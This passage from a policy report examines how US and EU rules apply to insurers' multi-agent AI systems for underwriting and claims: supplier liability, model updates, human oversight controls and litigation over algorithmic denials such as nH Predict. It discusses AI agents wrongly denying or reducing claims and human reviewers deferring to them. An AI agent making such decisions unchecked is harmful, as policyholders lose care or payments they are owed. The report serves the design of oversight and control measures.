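The opinion covers links between AI systems in one sentence, which tells insurers to consider those links when testing because they could affect overall security and performance. The Commission's approach to high-risk systems implies testing the whole chain, but the opinion doesn't ask for this.

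EIOPA asks insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias, including unlawful proxies. In an example taken from the Commission's guidance on sex discrimination, car insurers may charge more for powerful engines even if men tend to drive them, but may not base prices on a driver's height or weight, because these would stand in for sex. An annex describes five ways to measure fairness and warns that some can conflict with charging equal prices for equal risks. Insurers choose which to use and, as in Colorado, have no official threshold to meet.

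EIOPA's opinion excludes high-risk systems to avoid overlapping with the AI Act. That made sense when the Act's high-risk duties were a year away, but they have since moved to December 2027. Until then, neither those duties nor EIOPA's guidance will cover the life insurance workflow, while the guidance already covers a home insurance AI agent. The underlying insurance laws still apply to both, and a supervisor could reasonably ask a life insurer for at least as much as EIOPA expects from a home insurer.

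EIOPA plans to examine in August 2027 how national supervisors have applied the opinion, and has promised more detailed work on particular AI systems. Its main contribution since the opinion is a February 2026 survey of generative AI. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that the survey also covered levels of automation and agentic AI. The survey describes the market and sets no rules for agents. EIOPA (2026) announced that 49% of the insurers surveyed had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. Since 65% were already using generative AI, at least 16% of them, or about 55 insurers, were using it without such a policy. The opinion allows this if the insurers' general risk management rules cover AI.

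## Who answers when agents come from different suppliers

The European Commission would treat a chain of linked agents as one system, but one company rarely builds the whole chain. Suppose four companies are involved in the hail claim. A model company runs a general-purpose language model. A claims-software vendor uses that model to build agents that read the adjuster's notes, check the policy and recommend a payment. A data broker sells the vendor an estimate of each roof's age. The insurer licenses the vendor's software, and one of its adjusters approves or changes the recommendation.

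The homeowner has a contract with the insurer and has probably never heard of the other three. Each company knows something that the others can't easily find out:

| Company | What it knows first | What it should document | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | When the model changes | Versions, dates and known weaknesses | The model |
| Claims-software vendor | How the model, instructions and tools work together | Tests on claims, updates, and parts bought from others | The agents' instructions and checks, and the choice of model |
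| Data broker | Where each roof's age came from | Sources, dates and error rates | Wrong records |
| Insurer | What adjusters find on roofs and which claims customers dispute | The version used for each claim, approvals and overrides | The payment, and whether the system keeps running |

### Why the insurer stays responsible

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic start from the rule that an insurer is responsible for the systems it buys. Under the NAIC's draft *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*, released in July 2026, insurers remain "fully responsible" for complying with insurance law when they use outside data or models.

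Suppose the homeowner's policy pays actual cash value and the roof is ten years into a 20-year life, so the insurer owes $8,000. If the data broker lists the roof as 15 years old, the insurer will subtract $15,000 for wear instead of $10,000 and pay only $3,000. The insurer owes the homeowner the missing $5,000 whichever company made the mistake, and can then try to recover the cost from the vendor or the broker. This rule is sensible because the homeowner can't tell which company was at fault, and state insurance departments license insurers but not most of their suppliers.

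The rule works less well if the insurer can't see what it is responsible for. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, told a meeting of the NAIC in August 2026 that insurers don't have access to their suppliers' data sets and model details. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, replied that its members hadn't reported trouble getting information. Both could be right if insurers ask their suppliers for less than a regulator would. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, who has no stake in the dispute, told another NAIC meeting that insurers can find it much harder to obtain testing rights and notice of important updates than other controls.

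To carry its responsibility, an insurer needs its contracts to include:

- Testing rights: it can run its own past claims through the system whenever it likes and show the results to regulators.
- Notice of changes: the vendor tells it before a change takes effect, including a change to a part that the vendor buys from someone else.
- The power to stop: it can switch off one agent or the whole system without the vendor's help, and return to an earlier version or to its own staff.

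The power to stop an agent is of little use if the insurer no longer employs enough adjusters to do the work by hand. Imsirovic made a similar point about portability, meaning how easily a company can replace a tool once an important process depends on it.

Notice of model changes is the hardest term to secure, because the insurer usually has no contract with the model company. The vendor can't promise 30 days' notice of a new model if the model company gives it none. A better term would require the vendor to use a fixed, dated version of the model and to test the next version before switching. Model companies commonly offer dated versions, though they eventually retire them.

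The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires insurers' contracts for IT services that support critical or important functions to include audit rights and exit arrangements. American insurers mostly have to negotiate for these terms, and small ones have little bargaining power.

### What developers owe under Colorado's Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 exempts most insurers from its duties on automated decisions but places duties on their suppliers, which it calls developers. A developer is a company that sells covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), makes a component intended for it, or deliberately modifies another system so that it becomes covered ADMT. The claims-software vendor is clearly a developer, and the data broker probably is too if it markets its roof ages for claims decisions. A company that sells a general-purpose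 model may not be, because the Act excludes firms whose component ends up in covered ADMT without their actual knowledge. An insurer that builds a system only for its own use is not a developer either.

From 1 January 2027 a developer must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
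- its known limitations, including when not to use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its notices to consumers.

The developer must also announce material updates "within a reasonable time". An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect the system's outputs in a way that matters for the system's intended use. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer about them directly. The developer must keep records such as version numbers, changelogs and update notices for at least three years. That is long enough for a hail claim but, like the AI Act's six months for logs, too short for a 20-year life policy.

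The duty to disclose limitations covers only "known" ones, so a vendor that has never tested its agents on blurred photographs has nothing to disclose about them. The Colorado Department of Law asked in August whether its rules should make developers disclose their tests and results, or disclose that they did no testing. Requiring vendors to disclose that they did no testing would cost almost nothing, and few would want customers to see that admission.

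The department's draft rules also add a category that the Act doesn't mention, the "midstream developer". According to Byte Back (2026), this is a company that builds another firm's covered ADMT into its own covered ADMT product and supplies that product to another developer or a deployer. The midstream developer must make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on. If a claims-software vendor built a bought-in fraud-scoring or damage-scoring system into its product, the insurer should receive documents for both the system and the product. But the rule seems to apply only if the bought part is itself covered ADMT. A general-purpose language model may not be, in which case the vendor has no documents to pass on for the part most likely to change.

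It is unclear whether exempt insurers can count on any of this. The exemption does not remove them from the definition of a deployer, so the Act, read literally, still requires their suppliers to give them documentation and notices. Health insurers covered by HIPAA have a weaker claim, because the sections that define deployers and set developers' duties don't apply to them. The Department of Law has asked whether it should clarify that vendors operating a system for an exempt organisation have no obligations under the Act. Such a clarification would be a mistake for insurers, which need the same information to comply with insurance law.

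An insurer that hears about an update too late can't sue under the Act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a developer usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The insurer should therefore write the statutory duties into its contract so that it can enforce them itself.

### Who pays for discrimination

The Act also limits how companies may shift liability for discrimination. When covered ADMT materially influences a decision that leads to a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A contract clause is generally void if it makes one company cover liability for the other's acts or omissions. If a court awarded $1 million and found the vendor 30% at fault, the vendor would owe $300,000 and generally could not use its contract to make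 the insurer cover that amount. Either company may still buy insurance against the liability.

A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. That gives vendors a reason to describe their products' intended uses narrowly. An insurer that licenses a tool "to assist adjusters with roof claims" and then uses it on burst pipes may have to pay for all of the resulting harm.

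The rule covers only discrimination. If a wrong roof age from the broker costs a homeowner $5,000 without any discrimination, the companies can still divide the loss by contract however they like. It is unclear whether the ban on unfair discrimination in Colorado's insurance law is among the anti-discrimination laws that the section covers.

### When an EU insurer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers the duties of the provider, the Act's term for the supplier, to a deployer, such as a life insurer, that does any of the following:

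- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in its original compliance assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. A life insurer that adjusts which scores go to a human underwriter, within the range the vendor's instructions allow, remains a deployer. If the insurer replaces the vendor's language model with a cheaper one, it probably becomes the provider, because the vendor's accuracy tests no longer apply to the system.

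Changing a system's purpose may take no engineering. An underwriter who pastes medical records into a general office assistant and asks it to rate the applicant's health has arguably made it a high-risk system and the insurer its provider. Insurers therefore need rules about which tools their staff may use on applicants.

The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A model company can specify this with a line in its terms of use, which would leave the insurer with all of a provider's duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them. The insurer should read those terms before it builds anything.

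An insurer that assembles its own life underwriting workflow from bought parts is the provider from the start. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires it to have a written agreement with each supplier that sets out the information, technical access and help the insurer needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### The NAIC's framework for suppliers

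American regulators are trying to oversee suppliers directly. The NAIC's first draft applied to all lines of insurance, according to its minutes (NAIC, 2025), and its *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) required a senior officer of each vendor to certify the vendor's governance of every model that directly affects consumers. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that by March the working group was considering comments that could narrow the registration requirements. The July draft covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, mainly home, car and commercial cover. It therefore excludes the hail claim and the life insurance workflow, though the working group may add other uses later.

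Under the July draft, vendors would voluntarily register once with the NAIC. They would describe their governance, list the insurers that bought their data or models, and commit to answering regulators' questions by set deadlines. Data vendors would also explain how consumers can see and correct their records. Vendors or insurers would file the data and models with state regulators, who could forbid insurers to use a product if its vendor withheld information. Each year a senior leader at each vendor would attest that its governance works and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Vendors would report material changes.

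Vendors object most strongly to the attestation. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which analyses property for insurers, told the NAIC that a vendor doesn't control which rating plan an insurer puts a score into, so an insurer can use the same product lawfully or unlawfully. Laura Panesso of Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data, made the same objection. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, answered that vendors have far more staff than regulators and should take ownership of what they build. Rehor has the better argument about the wording, since an officer can't honestly certify decisions that other companies make. A narrower attestation, in which the vendor certifies that it has tested the product, disclosed its limits and reported its changes, would still serve Chou's aim.

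Vendors also worry that their confidential material could become public, because states, unlike the NAIC, are subject to open records laws. The draft would share confidential material only with states that can protect it, and Rehor wants filing duties to apply only in states that protect vendors' material as well as they protect insurers'. Rehor also asked that vendors get written notice and a chance to correct the problem before a state bans a product. That seems fair, because a sudden ban would disrupt every insurer that uses the product.

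Insurers' trade groups doubt that registration would be truly voluntary, since a vendor that keeps its methods from regulators could lose its customers in a state. They also say the framework duplicates existing filings. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, replied that vendors in many states already file as "advisory organizations", a category that doesn't fit them, and that without the framework each state would improvise its own solution.

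The draft doesn't define a material change or set a deadline for reporting one. Colorado's definition would be a good starting point, though the NAIC would do better to require notice before the change. Commenters sent 11 letters on the July draft, and the working group hoped to have a final text for the NAIC's autumn meeting in Dallas. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) list an hour-long session there on 16 November. It is unclear whether the group adopted the framework.

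### An overnight update

Suppose the model company replaces its model on a Sunday night. The insurer's agents normally recommend paying 82% of its 400 claims a day. On Monday they recommend paying 74%, which means they recommend refusing about 32 more claims. The adjusters, who are used to agreeing with the software, accept most of those recommendations.

The vendor should have noticed first, because it chose the model and could have locked the version. If it didn't, only the insurer could have, because no other company sees the results. With 400 claims a day, the daily share would usually vary between 78% and 86% by chance, so a drop to 74% should trigger an alarm on the first evening. With 50 claims a day, the normal range would be 71% to 93%, and an insurer would need about a week of claims to detect the same drop.

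The approval rate is only a warning sign. A storm can lower it by bringing in more claims for old damage, and a new model can refuse different people while the rate stays at 82%. To find out whether the new model is making worse decisions, the insurer should keep perhaps 500 past claims that experienced adjusters have already judged and run them through both versions. If the results differ on 50 claims, the insurer only needs to check which version was right on those 50. If the new model was wrong on most of them, the insurer should go back to the old version and reopen every claim refused since Sunday.

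The law gives patchy answers about who had to tell whom:

- Model company to vendor: in the EU, companies that supply general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date for firms that build on them. In Colorado, a general-purpose model company may owe the vendor nothing unless their contract requires it.
- Vendor to insurer: under Colorado's Act the vendor must give notice if it knew or should have known that the update would affect results, but "a reasonable time" could be after hundreds of refusals.
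- Insurer to customers: it must correct the wrongful refusals under its policies and the laws on claims settlement, whether or not anyone told it about the update.

In Colorado, nobody in this chain has a clear statutory duty to retest, because the Act requires disclosure, not testing. Insurers are still expected to test and monitor their systems under the NAIC's model bulletin and EIOPA's opinion. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new test, and a new model should be one of them. The vendor should test the update on a broad range of claims, but only the insurer can test it against its own policies.

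If the model in a high-risk life underwriting system in the EU were replaced after December 2027, the vendor would have to decide whether the change was a substantial modification. If so, the system would need a new compliance assessment. The vendor can avoid that by planning for replacement models in its original assessment and including the tests each one must pass, which a careful insurer would also want.

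### When many insurers depend on one model

The Sunday update would reach every insurer whose software uses the same model. Suppose ten insurers each face a 10% chance a year of a harmful update. If they use separate models that fail independently, an average of one insurer a year will be affected, and the chance that all ten are affected in the same year is one in ten billion. If all ten share a model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 10% chance each year that all ten are affected at once.

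Sharing a model therefore doesn't raise the average harm in this example, but it makes the harm harder to contain. If all ten insurers switched off their agents after the same hailstorm, they would compete for the same few spare adjusters. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using different models reduces the risk less than the calculation suggests.

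A shared supplier can also fail in ways unrelated to accuracy. According to the NAIC's minutes, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada reminded regulators that a July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled the systems of airlines and other large customers. Jim DeMarco of Microsoft mentioned a model that could no longer be exported from the United States, which could leave an insurer abroad needing a replacement at short notice.

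Sharing a model also has an advantage, because ten insurers that pool their results can detect a bad update sooner, and one repair fixes it for all of them. At present, each insurer sees only its own claims and has little reason to tell its competitors about a problem.

The NAIC's registry would help regulators see which insurers buy from the same vendor. It probably wouldn't show them which company supplies the vendor's language model, because a general-purpose language model isn't an underwriting or pricing model as the draft defines those terms. If 40 insurers used 15 vendors that all relied on one model, the registry would make the insurers look well diversified. Regulators could find this dependence by asking each vendor to name the outside models in its product and their versions. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, European supervisors can also designate an IT provider as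 critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly, whereas American state regulators have to work through the insurers or rely on vendors to cooperate.

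## Human oversight of underwriting and claims agents

When a faulty update reaches several insurers at once, their customers depend on employees who can notice and stop wrong decisions. Most insurers say they keep a human in the loop, and several US states and the EU AI Act require human involvement in some decisions. But human review protects applicants much less when the underwriter approves a summary without reading the medical records.

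### Where a person can stand

Insurers have five main ways to keep people in control of agents:

- Approving each case: nothing takes effect until a person agrees.
- Sampling: people check a random share of finished cases.
- Handling exceptions: the software decides routine cases and sends the rest to a person.
- Setting limits: people decide in advance how much money an agent may send and which records it may change.
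- Stopping and reversing: people can halt an agent and undo what it did.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best advised matching approval to the action, so that issuing a payment needs more than reading a file. Applied to insurance decisions, that suggests these controls:

| Action | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a policy | Limits on which records the agent can open | The lookup changes nothing, though it can expose private data |
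| Copying facts from documents | Sampling against the originals | Volume is high and mistakes often form a pattern |
| Changing an address or adding a driver | Limits, and a way to reverse the change | Employees can usually undo a mistake |
| Paying a small claim in full | Limits on each payment and on the daily total | A mistake costs the insurer little |
| Paying a large claim | Approval of each payment | The insurer may never recover the money |
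| Refusing cover, charging more, or denying or reducing a claim | Approval by someone who reads the evidence | The customer bears the cost of a mistake |
| Cancelling a life policy after a death | Approval by two people | The family could lose the whole sum insured |
| Changing a rating formula | Testing and approval before launch | One mistake affects every customer |

Agents increasingly take actions as well as look up information. According to the NAIC's draft minutes, Imsirovic cited a UK AI Security Institute review of more than 177,000 agent tools, which found that tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months. The review covered developers in general, not insurers.

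A limit works only if software outside the model enforces it. A model may misread an instruction never to pay more than $500, but a payment system with a $500 cap will reject any larger payment the agent requests. The insurer also needs a daily limit, because an agent that makes 2,000 payments of $500 sends out $1 million.

Sampling is good for finding patterns of error, but it does little to protect individual customers. If 40 of a day's 2,000 files (2%) contain a mistake, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but on average it will include only about three.

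Having people review only the exceptions has a different weakness, because the software must recognise that a case is unusual. Every agent in the life insurance example treated the file with the ten-day prednisone prescription as ordinary, so none would have sent it to a person. A fixed rule comparing the medical records with the pharmacy's records would have sent it for review.

Whether an insurer can reverse an action often depends on how quickly it notices the mistake. If an agent wrongly removes a customer's flood cover, an employee can restore it, unless a flood happens first. A short delay before such changes take effect, with a notice to the customer, is an inexpensive protection.

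Insurers should also be able to stop an agent in stages. They could first withdraw its permission to pay or deny claims but let it keep reading files, so adjusters would still have summaries to work from. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared an agent to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision, and told Imsirovic that insurers should plan for its failure as they plan for the sudden loss of a key employee.

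Imsirovic's main criticism was that too many insurers add AI tools without redesigning the work around them. A company may pilot a tool with two experienced adjusters who check every recommendation, then extend it to fifty adjusters without giving them time to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include the life insurance workflow, from 2 December 2027. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the controls into the system or specify controls for the insurer to set up. They must enable the people in charge to:

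- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Under Article 26, the insurer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

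Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so an insurer could propose automatic approval for some applicants and human approval for others. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict fully automated decisions, especially those that use health data.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. A life insurer could train its underwriters about automation bias, give them a stop button and still allow them only two minutes to review eighty pages of records. Regulators could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but they would need evidence of what the underwriters missed.

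### State laws on who may deny a health claim

American law is more specific about health insurance. Several states require a qualified person to make or approve a denial in utilization review, the process insurers use to check whether a treatment is medically necessary.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the most demanding of the four laws compared here. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make these decisions, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

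The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. An insurer may not issue a medical-necessity denial based "solely" on an AI system's output, and a competent clinician must review and approve the denial. The system may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and it must keep audit logs. Insurers must also tell the state where in the review they use AI, which would help an examiner map a workflow that uses several agents. The act explicitly allows AI to help with fast approvals.

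Nebraska bars insurers' reviewers from basing such decisions solely on an AI algorithm and requires them to disclose its use to patients and on a public website. According to Mondaq, Georgia's SB 444 forbids an AI system from issuing an adverse determination until a qualified person has conducted a review that includes a clinical peer. The system may not override the peer's judgement.

The four laws differ most in what they leave open:

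| State | Does the quoted rule cover delays? | Must the reviewer consider the patient's own history? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | No, only denials | Not explicitly, though the AI system must use it |
| Georgia | No, only adverse determinations | Not explicitly |
| Nebraska | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |

Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) describes Colorado's rule as covering a "denial or delay", but the act mentions only denials, so an agent that leaves a request waiting for three weeks may still comply. The word "solely" also weakens the Colorado and Nebraska laws, because a clinician who approves a denial after a glance has arguably taken part in the decision.

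Bills introduced in Florida in 2025 would have required a qualified person to make decisions to deny claims, in lines of insurance well beyond health, but they failed. Legislators introduced similar bills for the 2026 session, and it is unclear whether any became law. An insurer should look for the provision in the Florida Statutes before relying on a summary of state AI laws that includes Florida.

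The four laws in the table cover medical necessity, so they don't help the homeowner with hail damage. They also have limited effect on Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. Federal rules separately require a physician or other qualified professional to review a plan's medical-necessity denials.

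### UnitedHealth, Humana and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuits over algorithmic denials concern Medicare Advantage and a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on similar past patients. The contractor naviHealth began reviewing these stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020. Neither UnitedHealth nor the patients suing it dispute that naviHealth used the tool.

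The patients allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of physicians to end care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care. The news outlet STAT reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If so, reviewers had little freedom to disagree with the tool, even if a person handled every case.

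UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and therapists, are allowed to approve care but not deny it, and that about 122 physicians make the denials case by case, without relying on nH Predict.

According to the same memorandum, coordinators also use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, although they have the final say on the dates. A patient with a predicted stay of 14 days may therefore face a review sooner than one with a predicted stay of 25 days. The prediction can affect when a patient is at risk of a denial even if physicians judge every case independently.

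A federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 but let two contract claims proceed, because the company's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The case is now about whether the company kept that promise, so it could end without a ruling on the tool's accuracy. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend whether care should continue (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The court left open whether the tool decides coverage. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling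 Order*, 2026).

The complaint's "90% error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that means 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are almost no evidence of whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. The court's order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the tool together, the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

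Humana also used naviHealth. Its patients allege that nH Predict was the main factor in deciding how much care they received, and that naviHealth forced nurses and physicians to follow it. In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" and says that physicians make every denial individually and that nobody used the tool for at least one of the named patients. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed the claims under state statutes but allowed four others, including breach of contract and fraud. The court's *Order* (2026) gave the patients until 15 October 2026 to seek class status and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond.

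### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's case is about how much a physician must do for a review to count. Its PxDx process compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis code and identifies combinations that Cigna's policies don't cover. Cigna acknowledges that physicians then sign off on the denials.

The patients allege that physicians rejected claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, a figure from the news organisation ProPublica. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna disputes the figure and says that its physicians reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and that the process sped up approvals. That description doesn't mention the patient's medical records, and a physician may add little by checking two codes that software has already compared.

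In March 2025 the court dismissed the main claim for benefits but let some patients continue with claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The patients rely partly on a California statute that, even before SB 1120 mentioned AI, required physicians to decide medical necessity. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and the parties proposed a 29 October deadline for requesting class status, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

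### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government is testing a similar arrangement. Under the WISeR model, which began in six states on 1 January 2026, doctors must seek approval for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, which has mostly paid without requiring approval first. Private companies use AI to review the requests, and a licensed clinician must sign off on each denial. The test will run until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

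The companies earn a share of the savings. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS says this won't encourage denials, and that it will monitor them, cut payments to companies that perform badly and possibly remove those companies. But records obtained by EFF, a digital rights group, show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that increased its savings by more than about 11% through wrongful denials would still earn more after the largest cut, unless CMS removed it.

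The early results are mixed and incomplete:

- Denials: EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan.
- Changes after a first refusal: in Texas about 62% of requests won approval on first submission and 84% after review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.
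- Delays: the University of Washington's medical system reported that urgent approvals took 15 to 20 days instead of one, in figures published by Sen. Cantwell's office.

The Texas figures imply that about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first later succeeded. The first review may often have been wrong, or doctors may have left out documents and then supplied them. For comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. WISeR targets services that Medicare suspects are overused, so a higher refusal rate was likely even with perfect reviewers.

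Hospitals have a financial interest in faster approvals, but the reported delays are long enough to take seriously. A clinician's signature on each denial doesn't help a patient whose urgent request waits two weeks. In June 2026 members of Congress complained that CMS had published no comprehensive data, according to Rep. DelBene's office (2026). A finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, has also exposed the WISeR model to possible repeal, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms.

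### Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

The most useful experiments come from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and know the right answer. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

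A randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in 2025 tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice. Physicians given sound advice scored about 85%, while those given errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them was roughly 23 points lower. Training and awareness, which Article 14 emphasises, did not prevent this drop.

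Explanations didn't solve the problem either. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. A deliberately biased model cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and by 9.1 points when it also showed which parts of the X-ray it had used.

None of these participants worked in insurance, and an adjuster who checks a roof's age faces an easier task than a radiologist. But errors were common in the experiments. They would be rarer in a good claims system, and rare errors are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

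Combining people and software can still help. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but tended to gain when people were better than the AI. Claims may be such a case, because the experts in *InsClaimBench* were far better than the models at deciding whether to pay. An insurer should therefore compare people and software on each task before deciding whether a reviewer improves the result.

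An insurer could measure oversight directly by mixing 100 files with known mistakes into its reviewers' normal work over a few months. If reviewers caught 50 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. This would be much better evidence of oversight than a statement that a human is in the loop, and it could also show which kinds of mistake reviewers miss.

### What it costs to review 2,000 claims a day

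If an insurer receives 2,000 claims a day and a person spends five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews take about 167 hours. If each person reviews claims for six hours a day, the insurer needs 28 people every day. At the 1.2 seconds per claim alleged in the Cigna case, one person could finish in 40 minutes.

Five minutes is enough to compare a payment with an invoice, but not to read a long medical file or to resolve a dispute about the cause of a leak. The insurer could therefore let software approve claims and reserve denials for people. If the agents recommend refusing or reducing 18% of the claims, the choices look like this:

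| Approach | Claims reviewed | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on every claim | 2,000 | 167 |
| Five minutes on each refusal or reduction | 360 | 30 |
| Twenty minutes on each refusal or reduction | 360 | 120 |
| The same, plus five minutes on 150 sampled payments | 510 | 132.5 |

The last option gives four times as much attention as the first option to customers who stand to lose money, and it takes about a fifth less work. It also fits the state laws on health claims, and Allianz's pet claims system in Germany already works in a similar way.

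Automatic approval costs the insurer money when it pays claims it doesn't owe. Suppose 2% of recommended payments are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and reviewing costs $50 an hour. A five-minute review then costs $4.17 and saves an average of 1% of the payment, so it pays for itself only on claims above about $417. The break-even amount would fall if fraudsters learned that small claims are approved without review, so the insurer still needs to review a sample of them.

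### Where reserving denials for people falls short

The rule protects customers only if "approval" means they get everything they asked for. When the data broker supplied the wrong roof age, the software approved the homeowner's claim for $5,000 too little. The life insurer approved the prednisone applicant at a price 50% too high. Reductions, surcharges and exclusions should therefore go to a person, as refusals do.

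If software pays well-documented claims within minutes and sends the rest to a queue for human review, people with scattered medical records or poor photographs wait longer, and some groups may be overrepresented among them. The insurer should set a deadline for reviewing queued claims and compare waiting times between groups.

Some wrong approvals also hurt customers. A life insurer that accepts an application without noticing a misstatement may contest the policy if the insured person dies within two years. Automatic approval is safer if the insurer checks for misstatements at the start, when the applicant can still correct them.

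Reviewers who see only proposed denials may also get into the habit of agreeing with them. If 324 of the 360 recommendations are right, a reviewer who always agrees will be right 90% of the time but miss all 36 wrongful denials. Reviewers with the 46% success rate of the most experienced radiologists would catch about 16 of them, and about 20 customers a day would still be wrongly denied. Reviewers would be less able to rely on agreeing if they also saw claims that the software would have paid, and had to write down their own decision before seeing its recommendation.

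Those 20 customers would still need a way to get the decision changed, including by requesting a review after it takes effect.

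## Explaining a decision that several agents made

A customer who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on. In the life insurance example, the applicant pays $400 a year too much because the document reader entered "long-term" in her file, although nothing in her medical records indicated this. Whether she learns of the error depends on which notice laws apply, what the insurer's software recorded, and which part of the workflow the insurer bases its explanation on.

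### What US insurers must tell customers

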